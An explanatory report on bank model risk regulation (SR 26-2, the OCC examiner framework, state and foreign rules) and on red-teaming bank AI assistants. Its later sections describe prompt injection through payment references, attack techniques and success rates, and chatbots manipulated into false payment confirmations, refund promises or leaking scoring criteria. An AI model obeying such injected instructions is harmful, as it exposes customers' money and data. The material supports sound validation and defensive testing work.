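In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the harm to a bank when a model is wrong or misused. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have someone other than a model's builders validate it, and review each model at least once a year. They also asked for effective challenge, which means critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. The agencies had credit scores and loss forecasts in mind, but they defined a model broadly, and many banks stretched the definition to cover language models.

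On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. It also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method or system that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. The 2011 version did not require a model to be complex, so the new definition is narrower even without counting any exclusion for AI.

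Much of the older approach remains. Banks still have reason to keep an inventory, validate models before first use and monitor them afterwards, and the new text describes effective challenge in much the same terms. But the agencies no longer suggest an annual review, and the timing of validation now depends on the model. The quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' place in the organisation. In urgent cases, a bank can use a model before validation if it tells the people concerned about the model's limits and adds controls, such as a cap on its use.

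The amount of work depends on materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much business depends on its output) with its purpose. A model that prices a $20 billion mortgage portfolio deserves close review. A bank may only need to record the existence of a model that forecasts visitors to a branch, and watch for changes that would make it more material.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business that community banks normally don't.

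SR 26-2 is also non-binding. The agencies wrote that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

A second footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks remain responsible for these models and should use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults.

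### Which parts of the two systems remain inside

SR 26-2 covers only some components of the customer assistant and the loan-file reader. The agencies have not ruled on examples like these, so the table applies their definition as written.

| Component | Inside SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer assistant's language model | No | It is generative, and agentic when it starts payments |
| Payee list and payment limits | No | They are fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them |
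| Model that scores payments for fraud | Yes | It produces a statistical estimate and no text |
| Small detector that scores messages for prompt injection | Probably | It estimates a probability and generates nothing |
| Loan-file reader's language model | No | It is generative, even when its output is one number |
| Credit scoring model | Yes | It turns applicants' data into an estimate of risk |
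| Debt-to-income rule | No | It is simple arithmetic |

The footnote does not define "generative", which leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model to sort customers' questions into 77 categories. The model was built to generate text, but the bank uses it as an ordinary classifier. A cautious bank would put it in the inventory and validate it, because doing so takes little effort and a classifier is easy to test.

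The loan-file reader's mistakes also come under SR 26-2 when they feed into the credit scoring model. The guidance treats input quality as one factor in a model's risk, and a sound test of the scoring model includes a critical review of its data. If the reader gets 3% of incomes wrong, the scoring model's validators have to consider how those errors affect its scores. The guidance also covers aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same data. If the lender uses the reader's income figure for approval, pricing and the credit limit, one misread pay slip affects all three.

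Because of the exclusion, a lender that replaced its scoring model with a language model and asked it for each applicant's probability of default would move that estimate outside SR 26-2, the most detailed federal guidance on testing such estimates, even though the decision would be just as important and probably harder to explain. The lender would still have to govern the new system under the footnote, and the law on credit decisions would still apply.

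In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites banks and the public to comment, often before an agency drafts new guidance. There is no sign that the agencies had issued it by early December, and neither the press nor law firms mentioned one when they reported on the OCC's next step in November.

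### The OCC's framework for examiners

In May, the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) concluded that guidance was coming, based on an OCC report on risks to banks that warned AI was making fraud and cyberattacks faster and easier to carry out. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents.

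The name follows an executive order of September 2026. The framework uses "super intelligence", or SI, to cover the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence and their expected progress, so a simple chatbot counts. The OCC disclosed that it used SI to help prepare the document and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework creates no duties for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and most of its suggestions use "may" or "could". It is still likely to influence banks, because they typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A bank that knows what its examiner will look at also has a reason to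 prepare for it.

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. Two of the components, human controls and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
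| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
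| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

The first component covers much the same information as the threat model described earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, who or what may call on it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person has to review or suspend it. For the customer assistant, the bank would record that only a logged-in customer can start a conversation and that the assistant can read that customer's transactions but can't add payees.

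A bank may then classify the system by its potential consequences. The factors include how reversible a mistake is, how sensitive the data is and how many other systems depend on the output. The section on the written policy explains the framework's example method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

Cybersecurity is the framework's component most closely related to prompt injection. Controls may cover the system's whole life, from secure development and access management to incident response and recovery. The framework also treats the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface (everything an attacker could try to use). This supports the limits on tools and payments described earlier.

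The data governance component covers quality, lineage, access, retention and representativeness. Data is representative if it resembles the cases the system will meet. A lender might test its loan-file reader on 2,000 pay slips from large employers, get excellent results and then use it on self-employed applicants' tax returns. The test data would be otherwise sound, but unrepresentative because it left out the harder documents.

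Performance monitoring may cover both average results and rare events that could cause serious harm, since a good average can hide a stolen payment. The framework also mentions real-time monitoring, which suits payments better than a monthly report.

Testing belongs to the assurance pillar. Its range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on how important the use is, so a tool that drafts internal emails needs less testing than an assistant with access to payments. The framework leaves the choice of tests to the bank, and the next section describes the main ones.

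The framework's model risk component also brings back some of what SR 26-2 left out. Some model risk management principles may help with generative AI, but a bank may have to adapt them for systems whose answers vary from one run to the next or whose supplier keeps updating them. If a supplier replaces a model in March, for example, a validation report from January provides little information about the new one. The operational resilience component also goes further than older guidance by covering outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as a customer's personal agent that logs in to pay a bill.

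The framework is less clear about risk appetite, the amount of risk a board is willing to accept. Banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, but under the governance component the board and senior management may establish one. A bank can satisfy both passages by adding AI to its existing limits, for instance by counting losses caused by the assistant towards its operational loss limit.

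### What examiners ask, and the states' guide

Examiners had started asking about AI well before the framework. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in every routine examination. Examiners asked, in writing and in meetings, about higher-risk uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening (checking customers and payments against lists of people and companies that banks may not deal with). The agencies had not prescribed any particular practice and treated the questions mainly as fact-finding.

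According to Schroeder, supervisors have also been asking which advanced models banks use, what limits banks place on them and how banks monitor them. A bank can prepare answers to these questions and to the earlier ones about data access and shutting a system down. For the loan-file reader, it could show the form the model fills in, the outside records used to check its figures and last month's error rate. Written answers also commit the bank to claims that examiners can check. If the bank says its assistant cannot pay a stranger, an examiner can ask to see the test at the next visit.

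On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators, released a guide for examiners on inspecting AI. It applies to state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The guide gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers for sorting AI uses by risk, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the guide covers generative AI.

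State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, Pape notes. Most are small, and the OCC's framework applies to none of them. The guide also covers companies that are not banks, which may matter even more for the loan-file reader because such companies make a large share of American mortgages. State agencies, rather than the OCC, examine independent mortgage lenders. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling institutions how they expected them to document their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

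The federal agencies have no shared equivalent. Cain points out in *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations* that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which federal and state agencies agree on common examination methods, has not published a booklet on AI. A bank that switches from a national to a state charter, or buys a lender licensed in ten states, may therefore face different questions about the same chatbot.

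### What binds a bank and what only guides it

A bank can ignore SR 26-2 without breaking any rule, but it can't ignore the laws that apply to everything it does:

| Source | Does it bind? | What it means for the two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsafe or unsound practices | Yes | The agencies can order a bank to stop using a system that endangers its finances |
| Information security standards | Yes | The bank must assess threats to customer data, control access and test its main safeguards |
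| Consumer and fair-lending law | Yes | The assistant must not deceive customers, and refused applicants must get accurate reasons |
| SR 26-2 | No | It describes sound practice for the scoring and fraud models |
| OCC examiner framework | No | It suggests what an OCC examiner may look at |
| CSBS guide | No | It does the same for state examiners |

The FS AI RMF, an industry framework covered in the section on the written policy, is voluntary as well.

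The agencies' information security standards are called "guidelines", but they implement the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and an agency can order a bank that falls short to submit a plan and follow it. The standards require a bank to identify reasonably foreseeable threats to customer information. A national cybersecurity agency has publicly warned about prompt injection, so a bank would struggle to argue that an attack on its assistant was unforeseeable. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) lists cybersecurity regulations separately from supervisory guidance, and a bank could usefully organise its own list the same way.

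Supervisory guidance, by contrast, does not have the force of law, as the agencies confirmed in formal rules in 2021, but it has often worked as if it did. A contributor to American Banker recalls that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress. The contributor expects examiners to keep asking for a bank's monitoring, testing and effective challenge of generative AI on safety and soundness grounds, regardless of what SR 26-2 leaves out.

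However, examiners at the OCC and the FDIC now have less room to turn such questions into formal criticism. A rule the two agencies completed in 2026 defines "unsafe or unsound practice" for the first time and ties it to material financial risk, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) explains. The rule also lets examiners issue a "matter requiring attention", a written criticism that a bank must address, only for an actual violation of banking law or for conduct that departs from prudent standards and has caused or could cause material financial harm.

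The rule also ends supervisory recommendations, a milder form of criticism, according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026). Examiners can still cite any other violation of banking law. Their conclusions must rest on "objective facts and sound reasoning", which may give banks new grounds for appeal.

Suppose an examiner finds that the customer assistant obeys instructions hidden in payment references. The bank's limits restrict the likely loss to $200,000, a tiny sum for a bank with $30 billion in assets, and nobody has lost money yet. If the examiner must measure harm against the bank's own finances, this flaw may not justify a matter requiring attention, and the examiner can no longer issue a recommendation instead. The examiner could still act if the flaw breached the information security standards, or if the assistant had already sent customers' money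 to thieves and the bank had refused to give those customers the refunds the law requires. It is too early to know how strictly examiners will apply the new test to AI.

### Singapore, Britain and the European Union

Other jurisdictions have generally kept generative AI inside their main frameworks, though they differ in how far those frameworks bind.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk for all financial institutions, explicitly covering generative AI and agents. A bank would have to identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. Controls on data, fairness, human oversight, testing and suppliers would depend on the rating. The consultation ended on January 31, 2026, and the draft allowed banks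 12 months to adjust after the final version. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a bank follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk, so they carry more weight than SR 26-2 does by its own terms.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its model risk principles in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. SS1/23 defines a model much as SR 11-7 does, except that the output can be qualitative. A recommendation to refuse a loan, or even a written summary of an applicant's finances, can therefore count as model output. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying some of the same controls to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on decisions, whereas SR 26-2 leaves out rule-based software. But SS1/23 formally covers only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements,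 which excludes many smaller lenders.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except for systems that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect the systems against attacks, including poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A bank that uses such a system must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to December 2, 2027.

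The loan-file reader would be high-risk if it recommended approval or refusal. If it only copied income figures into a form, the lender might argue that it performs a narrow procedural task, which is exempt under the Act. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation under the Act. A lender that wants the exemption would therefore have to keep the loan-file reader's job very simple. The customer assistant is not high-risk as long as it does not judge creditworthiness. But since August 2026, its supplier has had to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

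The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025. It covers all of a bank's information technology, including any language model the bank rents, and does not single out AI. A bank must manage technology risks, test its systems regularly and keep a register of its technology contracts. Those contracts must cover matters such as security, the location of data and the bank's right to audit suppliers of important functions.

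DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system. The first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through one of the listed cloud businesses, so the authorities may see how the service runs without overseeing the developer that trains the model.

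| | Covers generative AI? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | No | None |
| US: OCC examiner framework | Yes | None for banks |
| Singapore: MAS draft guidelines | Yes | Not law, but affects the regulator's view of a bank |
| UK: SS1/23 | Yes, if the system meets its broad definition of a model | A supervisor's expectations |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, with strict duties for credit assessment from December 2027 | Law |
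| EU: DORA | Yes, as part of a bank's technology | Law |

A bank that operates in several of these places would probably find it cheaper to validate its language models everywhere than to maintain a separate standard for its American business.

### The dispute over the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion argue that the older method never suited language models. The contributor to American Banker wrote that applying it rigidly created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment, and that the OCC was right to remove it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI and has been working with foreign regulators to emphasise innovation, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*.

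The agencies excluded both the customer assistant and the loan-file reader in the same sentence, but the argument about fit is stronger for the assistant. A central part of validation is comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, such as how many borrowers defaulted. A chat reply has no such outcome. There are many acceptable ways to explain a fee, and the next customer will ask in different words. An income figure taken from a loan file can be checked against the pay slip, so a lender can draw a sample, count the errors and track the error rate each month, as SR 26-2 suggests for other models.

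Critics object mainly that in April the agencies put nothing in the old guidance's place. The same contributor to American Banker sees the risk in the lack of a replacement rather than in the removal of a framework that does not fit. Another opinion piece in American Banker warns banks not to treat the agencies' silence as permission, because criminals target financial institutions heavily and are adopting AI faster than traditional governance can adapt.

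In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system and asked for legislation that would move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to drop their new limits on criticism by examiners, arguing that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

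In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

Banks lost a common reference point when SR 26-2 left out generative AI. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to delay a risky chatbot could cite a document that the business unit, the board and the examiner all recognised. After April, the validator had to persuade colleagues with their own arguments, or with the bank's own policy if it had a good one. Including generative AI in SR 26-2 would not have given examiners any new power, because nothing in it is enforceable.

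The attorneys general and Warren made their case before the OCC published its framework, which supplies part of that reference point for national banks. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC appear to have published nothing comparable, so many state-chartered banks depend on the CSBS guide. Warren's objection still stands, because the framework helps examiners find weak controls but does not change what they may do about them. The bank's own validators therefore matter more, since they can stop a launch over a flaw too small for an examiner to criticise.

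## Red teaming as part of model validation

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with permission. The testers aim for a harmful result, such as an unauthorised payment, and change their approach when an attempt fails. This can help validators discover that a customer assistant is unsafe in time to stop its launch. A test on ordinary customers' questions is unlikely to show that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in a payment reference, because ordinary customers don't write such instructions.

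### How red teaming differs from other tests

Like red teaming, a penetration test is an attack with permission, but it usually targets conventional software and networks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Ordinary validation measures how well a system does its intended job.

| Test | Example for the customer assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
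| Penetration test | Call the payment function without logging in | Prompt injection, which needs no break-in |
| Benchmark | Run AgentDojo's banking tasks on the model | Faults in the bank's own tools, limits and system prompt |
| Ordinary validation | Check 2,000 answers about fees against the loan terms | Anything an honest customer would not type |
| Red teaming | Try every available route to an unauthorised payment | Attacks the testers did not think of or had no time for |

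Testers can also simulate unusual but honest use, such as a customer writing in two languages at once. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* treats this as a separate method from red teaming. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, ran a pilot in which specialist firms tested companies' AI applications. These firms used red teaming when they needed to vary their prompts or hold long conversations, including in tests of some internal tools that a malicious employee could misuse.

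### Where it fits in validation

The US model risk guidance, SR 26-2, excludes the assistant's language model, but its three parts of validation still give a bank a useful structure.

Conceptual soundness concerns whether a model's design and assumptions suit its purpose. Red teamers also start with the design, tracing which untrusted text reaches the model and which tools the model can call. Before attacking anything, they may find a fault such as a design that asks customers to confirm payments in the chat.

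Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, works poorly for chat replies. A red-team attack has an outcome that validators can check, such as whether money left a test account. They can therefore count how many attacks succeed, even though the system is otherwise hard to score.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when conditions change. For the assistant, this includes repeating old attacks after an update and trying new ones as criminals invent them.

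Red teaming also supports effective challenge, because a recording of the assistant paying the wrong person is hard for a product manager to dismiss. But the recording only helps if the testers can take it to someone with the authority to delay the launch.

### An exercise on the customer assistant

Suppose a bank plans to launch the assistant in two months and gives four testers three weeks to attack it. Two are security engineers, one investigates payment fraud and one handles complaints.

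Testers take the scope from the threat model described earlier. For each thing worth protecting, they set an attack goal with a clear test of success, such as "a payment leaves the account that the customer did not request". They also write down what they will not test, such as an attack by one of the supplier's employees, so that nobody later assumes they covered it.

The rules of engagement are a written agreement on how the testers may behave. The testers work on a copy of the assistant with invented customers but the same model version, settings, filters and payment limits as the real one. The agreement names someone who can stop the test and explains what to do if real customer data appears. It also states whether the bank's monitoring staff will be told about the test. If they aren't told, the bank can also learn whether they notice the attacks.

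The testers begin by writing attacks by hand, because people who know the bank can find weaknesses in how it works. The fraud investigator, for example, might remember that customers selling cars often ask whether the buyer has paid. The team then uses an attacker model to write hundreds of variations on promising ideas and revise them after each reply. A program checks the test accounts after every attempt.

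Suppose they make 300 attempts at each of five goals:

| What the testers tried to make the assistant do | Successes | Loss from one success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal part of its system prompt | 180 | Almost none, since the prompt contains no secrets | Accept |
| Promise to refund a $35 fee | 90 | $35 and a complaint | Restrict: send refund requests to staff |
| Confirm a payment that never arrived | 45 | Perhaps $5,000, if the customer hands over a car | Fix before launch |
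| Send $50 to a saved payee without being asked | 3 | $50, and up to $150 a day | Restrict: offer the payment function only when the customer requests a payment |
| Pay someone who is not a saved payee | 0 | Potentially thousands of dollars | Test the payee check separately |

The leaked system prompt is the most frequent failure but the least harmful. An attempt to get a refund promise costs the bank about $10 on average (30% × $35), while an attempt to get the false confirmation costs someone about $750 (15% × $5,000). The testers should also consider how many customers one attacker can reach and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

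### What 300 attempts can show

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300 attempts.

The same formula shows what a result of zero is worth. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

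(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on an attack's success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Zero successes in 300 attempts are therefore compatible with an attack that would work against almost 100 of every 10,000 customers. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

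Results above zero need a confidence interval as well. The three successes in 300 give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.9%. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a study outside finance, is a good example of how to report this. Against Llama 3.1 70B, attacks written by Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 1.67% of attempts (interval 1.13–2.45%), while those written by the small model Phi-3.5-mini succeeded in 13.00% (11.39–14.80%). The intervals do not overlap, so the choice of attacker made a real difference.

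That comparison also shows the limit of the formulas. A confidence interval accounts for chance only within the kinds of attack that the testers sampled, not for attacks they never tried. Running one prompt 300 times measures only how much the model's answers to that prompt vary. Running 300 prompts from one list measures how the model handles that list, but a fraudster may use a prompt that is not on it.

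*Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025) reports the results of attacks with financial goals on nine models. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its text, succeeded 93.68% of the time on Qwen2.5 72B and never on Claude Sonnet 4. But X-Teaming, an automated method that spreads an attack over up to five messages, succeeded at least 81% of the time on every model in the comparison. A bank that tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with FlipAttack would have missed its vulnerability to X-Teaming.

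### Retest and report

After the engineers make their changes, the testers repeat the attacks that succeeded. They need enough attempts to tell whether an attack now fails because of the changes or by chance. If the changes had no effect on an attack that works 1% of the time, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 new attempts would all fail. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to 5%. The testers should also reword the attacks, since a filter may have learned to block only the original text. They should also confirm that the assistant can still do its ordinary work.

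The red team's report should give the text of each attack, the versions and settings, the number of attempts and the areas nobody tested. It contains working attacks, so the bank has to restrict access to it. For each finding, a named manager then decides whether to fix the fault, restrict what the assistant can do or accept the risk. A manager who accepts a risk should record the reason and a date to reconsider it, because the risk can grow. For example, a leaked system prompt would matter much more if an engineer later put a password in it.

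### Red-team studies built for finance

General benchmarks rarely include the rules and permissions that a bank's agent works under, so researchers have built finance-specific tests. The results of these tests vary greatly.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents in 31 simulated financial settings, such as loan approval and the review of cross-border payments. The settings contained 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations. The researchers tried eight attack techniques on each weakness, 856 attacks in all, and judged success from the agent's tool calls, the conversation and changes to the database.

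| Model | Average attack success rate | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last column is more useful to a bank because an attacker needs only one technique that works. The ranking of the two Claude models depends on the column. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded against Haiku, but those attacks exploited more of the weaknesses.

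These figures also show why the formula for repeated attempts can mislead. If the eight techniques had succeeded independently at Haiku's average rate of 6.7%, together they would have exploited about 43% of the weaknesses. The actual share was 26%, because the techniques tended to succeed on the same weaknesses. One repair may therefore stop several attacks.

Role play and hypothetical scenarios generally worked better than technical tricks such as encoding the request. On several models, attacks succeeded most often on insurance tasks. They usually succeeded less often on lending tasks, perhaps because lending has clearer numerical rules. Yang and colleagues also tested three detectors. The most sensitive, Llama Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of ordinary requests. Most of the tested models date from 2025. The researchers acknowledge that their success rate treats every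 successful attack as equally serious.

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) addressed that last problem in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*. Their benchmark has 989 prompts that request help with misconduct such as money laundering, loan fraud and market manipulation. They gave the prompts to nine models with public weights and at most 72 billion parameters. Three other models judged each answer, and an attack counted as successful if at least two of them found that the answer disclosed harmful, usable instructions.

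The first prompt succeeded between 53% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. When it failed, an attacker model used the judges' comments to improve its next message. The success rate against Nemotron 3 Nano, the most resistant model at first, rose from 53% to 76% by the second round and 96% by the fifth. Against Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 59% to 80%. A model's result on one message was therefore a poor guide to how well it resisted repeated attempts.

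These rates are much higher than a bank should expect from its own assistant, because the study's system prompt told each model to act as a former "black-hat trader" who explains financial crimes "without moral judgment". A bank's system prompt would discourage such explanations. The study also measures how easily a model can help someone commit a crime, which is a different risk from the theft of a customer's money.

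The study's scoring method is still worth examining. With the researchers' settings, each answer scores

0.5*S* − 0.5*H* × *w* × (1 − 0.2*d*) − 0.1*E*

Here *S* is the share of judges who found that the model refused and offered a safe alternative, *H* is the share who found harmful instructions, and *d* is the share who noticed a legal or ethical disclaimer. Each judge who found harm rates its severity as 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and *w* is the average of these ratings. *E* measures how much the judges disagreed, from 0 to 1. If all three judges find a very severe disclosure with no disclaimer, the answer scores −0.5. A disclaimer raises the score only to −0.4, which is sensible because a fraudster can ignore the disclaimer.

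By the fifth round, most models had success rates above 95%, but their average scores still differed, ranging from −0.363 to −0.266. However, an average can hide the worst failures. A model that gives severe criminal advice half the time and an ideal answer the other half scores 0, the same as a model that refuses everything without comment. A bank that uses a score like this should list the most harmful results separately.

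The study closest to the customer assistant is Leal (2026), *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable*. Leal, a researcher at the outsourcing company TELUS Digital, set up 24 models as bank customer-service assistants. Automated attacks succeeded between 1% and more than 64% of the time. One prompt, presented as a researcher's inquiry, obtained credit-scoring criteria and their weights. The results show that the problem is widespread, but a bank cannot use them to choose a model because the article does not give the number of attempts or the full set of prompts.

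### Published tests of banks' own systems

Researchers can publish attacks on a fictional bank more easily than a bank can publish attacks on its own systems. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot came closer than most programmes to publishing tests of real banks' systems. It began in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation explains that the rules required an outside tester and a test of the whole application, not just the underlying model. Its list of participants includes two banks, Standard Chartered and UOB, both tested by the accounting firm PwC.

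Standard Chartered's system drafts emails to wealthy clients, and a relationship manager reviews them. According to AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), the bank supplied 20 invented customer profiles, then worked with PwC to create more, including unusual cases. PwC checked the drafts for invented facts, contradictions and banned content, such as promises about returns. The unusual cases were explicitly non-adversarial, so this careful validation exercise did not include red teaming.

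The results are confidential. The bank's staff spent about 100 hours on the test and PwC's staff spent about 520, while the language models cost only a few hundred dollars. Contracts and internal reviews also took considerable time before testing could start. A bank should therefore expect skilled people to be the main expense, even when models do much of the checking.

One test in the pilot used adversarial prompts on a customer-service chatbot, but the chatbot was run by a technology company, Fourtitude, rather than a bank or lender. The testers applied ten attack methods to prompts about sensitive cultural, racial, religious and safety topics, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025). This could show whether a chatbot would insult a customer, but not whether an attacker could get it to make a fraudulent payment.

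Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, runs a sandbox where banks can test generative AI under controlled conditions. HSBC tested a customer chatbot there in simulated conversations (HSBC, 2025). The first group of banks finished in October 2025. HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025) recommends the resulting report to all banks for its guidance on evaluating and monitoring outputs. The banks identified and tested ways to reduce false answers, according to HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025).

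A second group of 27 uses from 20 banks began trials in early 2026, the Digital Policy Office reports. Several participants planned to use AI to attack their own defences against deepfakes and other digital fraud, according to the Hong Kong Government. This is closer to red teaming, but it tests for fraud against the bank's systems generally rather than prompt injection specifically.

Neither programme appears to have published an attack success rate for a named bank's assistant. Banks have good reasons to keep working attacks secret, but this makes it hard for a smaller bank to know what result is normal. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that should make results easier to compare, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*.

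### Judges that mislabel results

Most automated tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. In Singapore's pilot, testers used such judges in 14 of the 17 applications and human reviewers in 13, partly to check the automated scores. Leal found replies that a cursory check could easily misclassify, in which the chatbot first refused to help and then disclosed the information anyway.

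Even small error rates distort the result when successful attacks are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge misses 20% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. The measured rate will be

(0.01 × 0.80) + (0.99 × 0.02) = 2.8%

This is almost three times the true rate. If the judge instead misses every response that refuses and then discloses the information anyway, the measured rate will be too low, and the testers may report zero successes for an attack that regularly works.

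The best solution is to use a program instead of a judge where possible. A program can check whether money moved or whether an invented account number appeared in the reply. Promises and advice need interpretation, so people should read a random sample of the replies that the judge marked as safe. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, probably fewer than 1% of the replies marked as safe are unsafe. In the Fourtitude test, experts reviewed only the replies that scored badly, which can correct false alarms but cannot reveal attacks that the judge missed.

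### Suppliers and silent changes

A bank that uses a supplier's model may not be free to red-team it. Suppliers commonly forbid customers to bypass their safeguards without permission, and might suspend the bank's account after a burst of automated attacks. Even a cooperative supplier may withhold details of how the model works. Standard Chartered and PwC could not test planned features of the email system because the pilot did not yet include them.

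A bank can learn a lot from red teaming without the supplier's confidential information. Testers can hide an instruction in an invented payment reference to test the bank's own application, where the bank controls the tools, limits and logs around the model. The bank should still get the supplier's written permission. If the supplier refuses all adversarial testing, the bank has no direct evidence of how its assistant behaves under attack, and should not give the assistant any function that could do serious harm.

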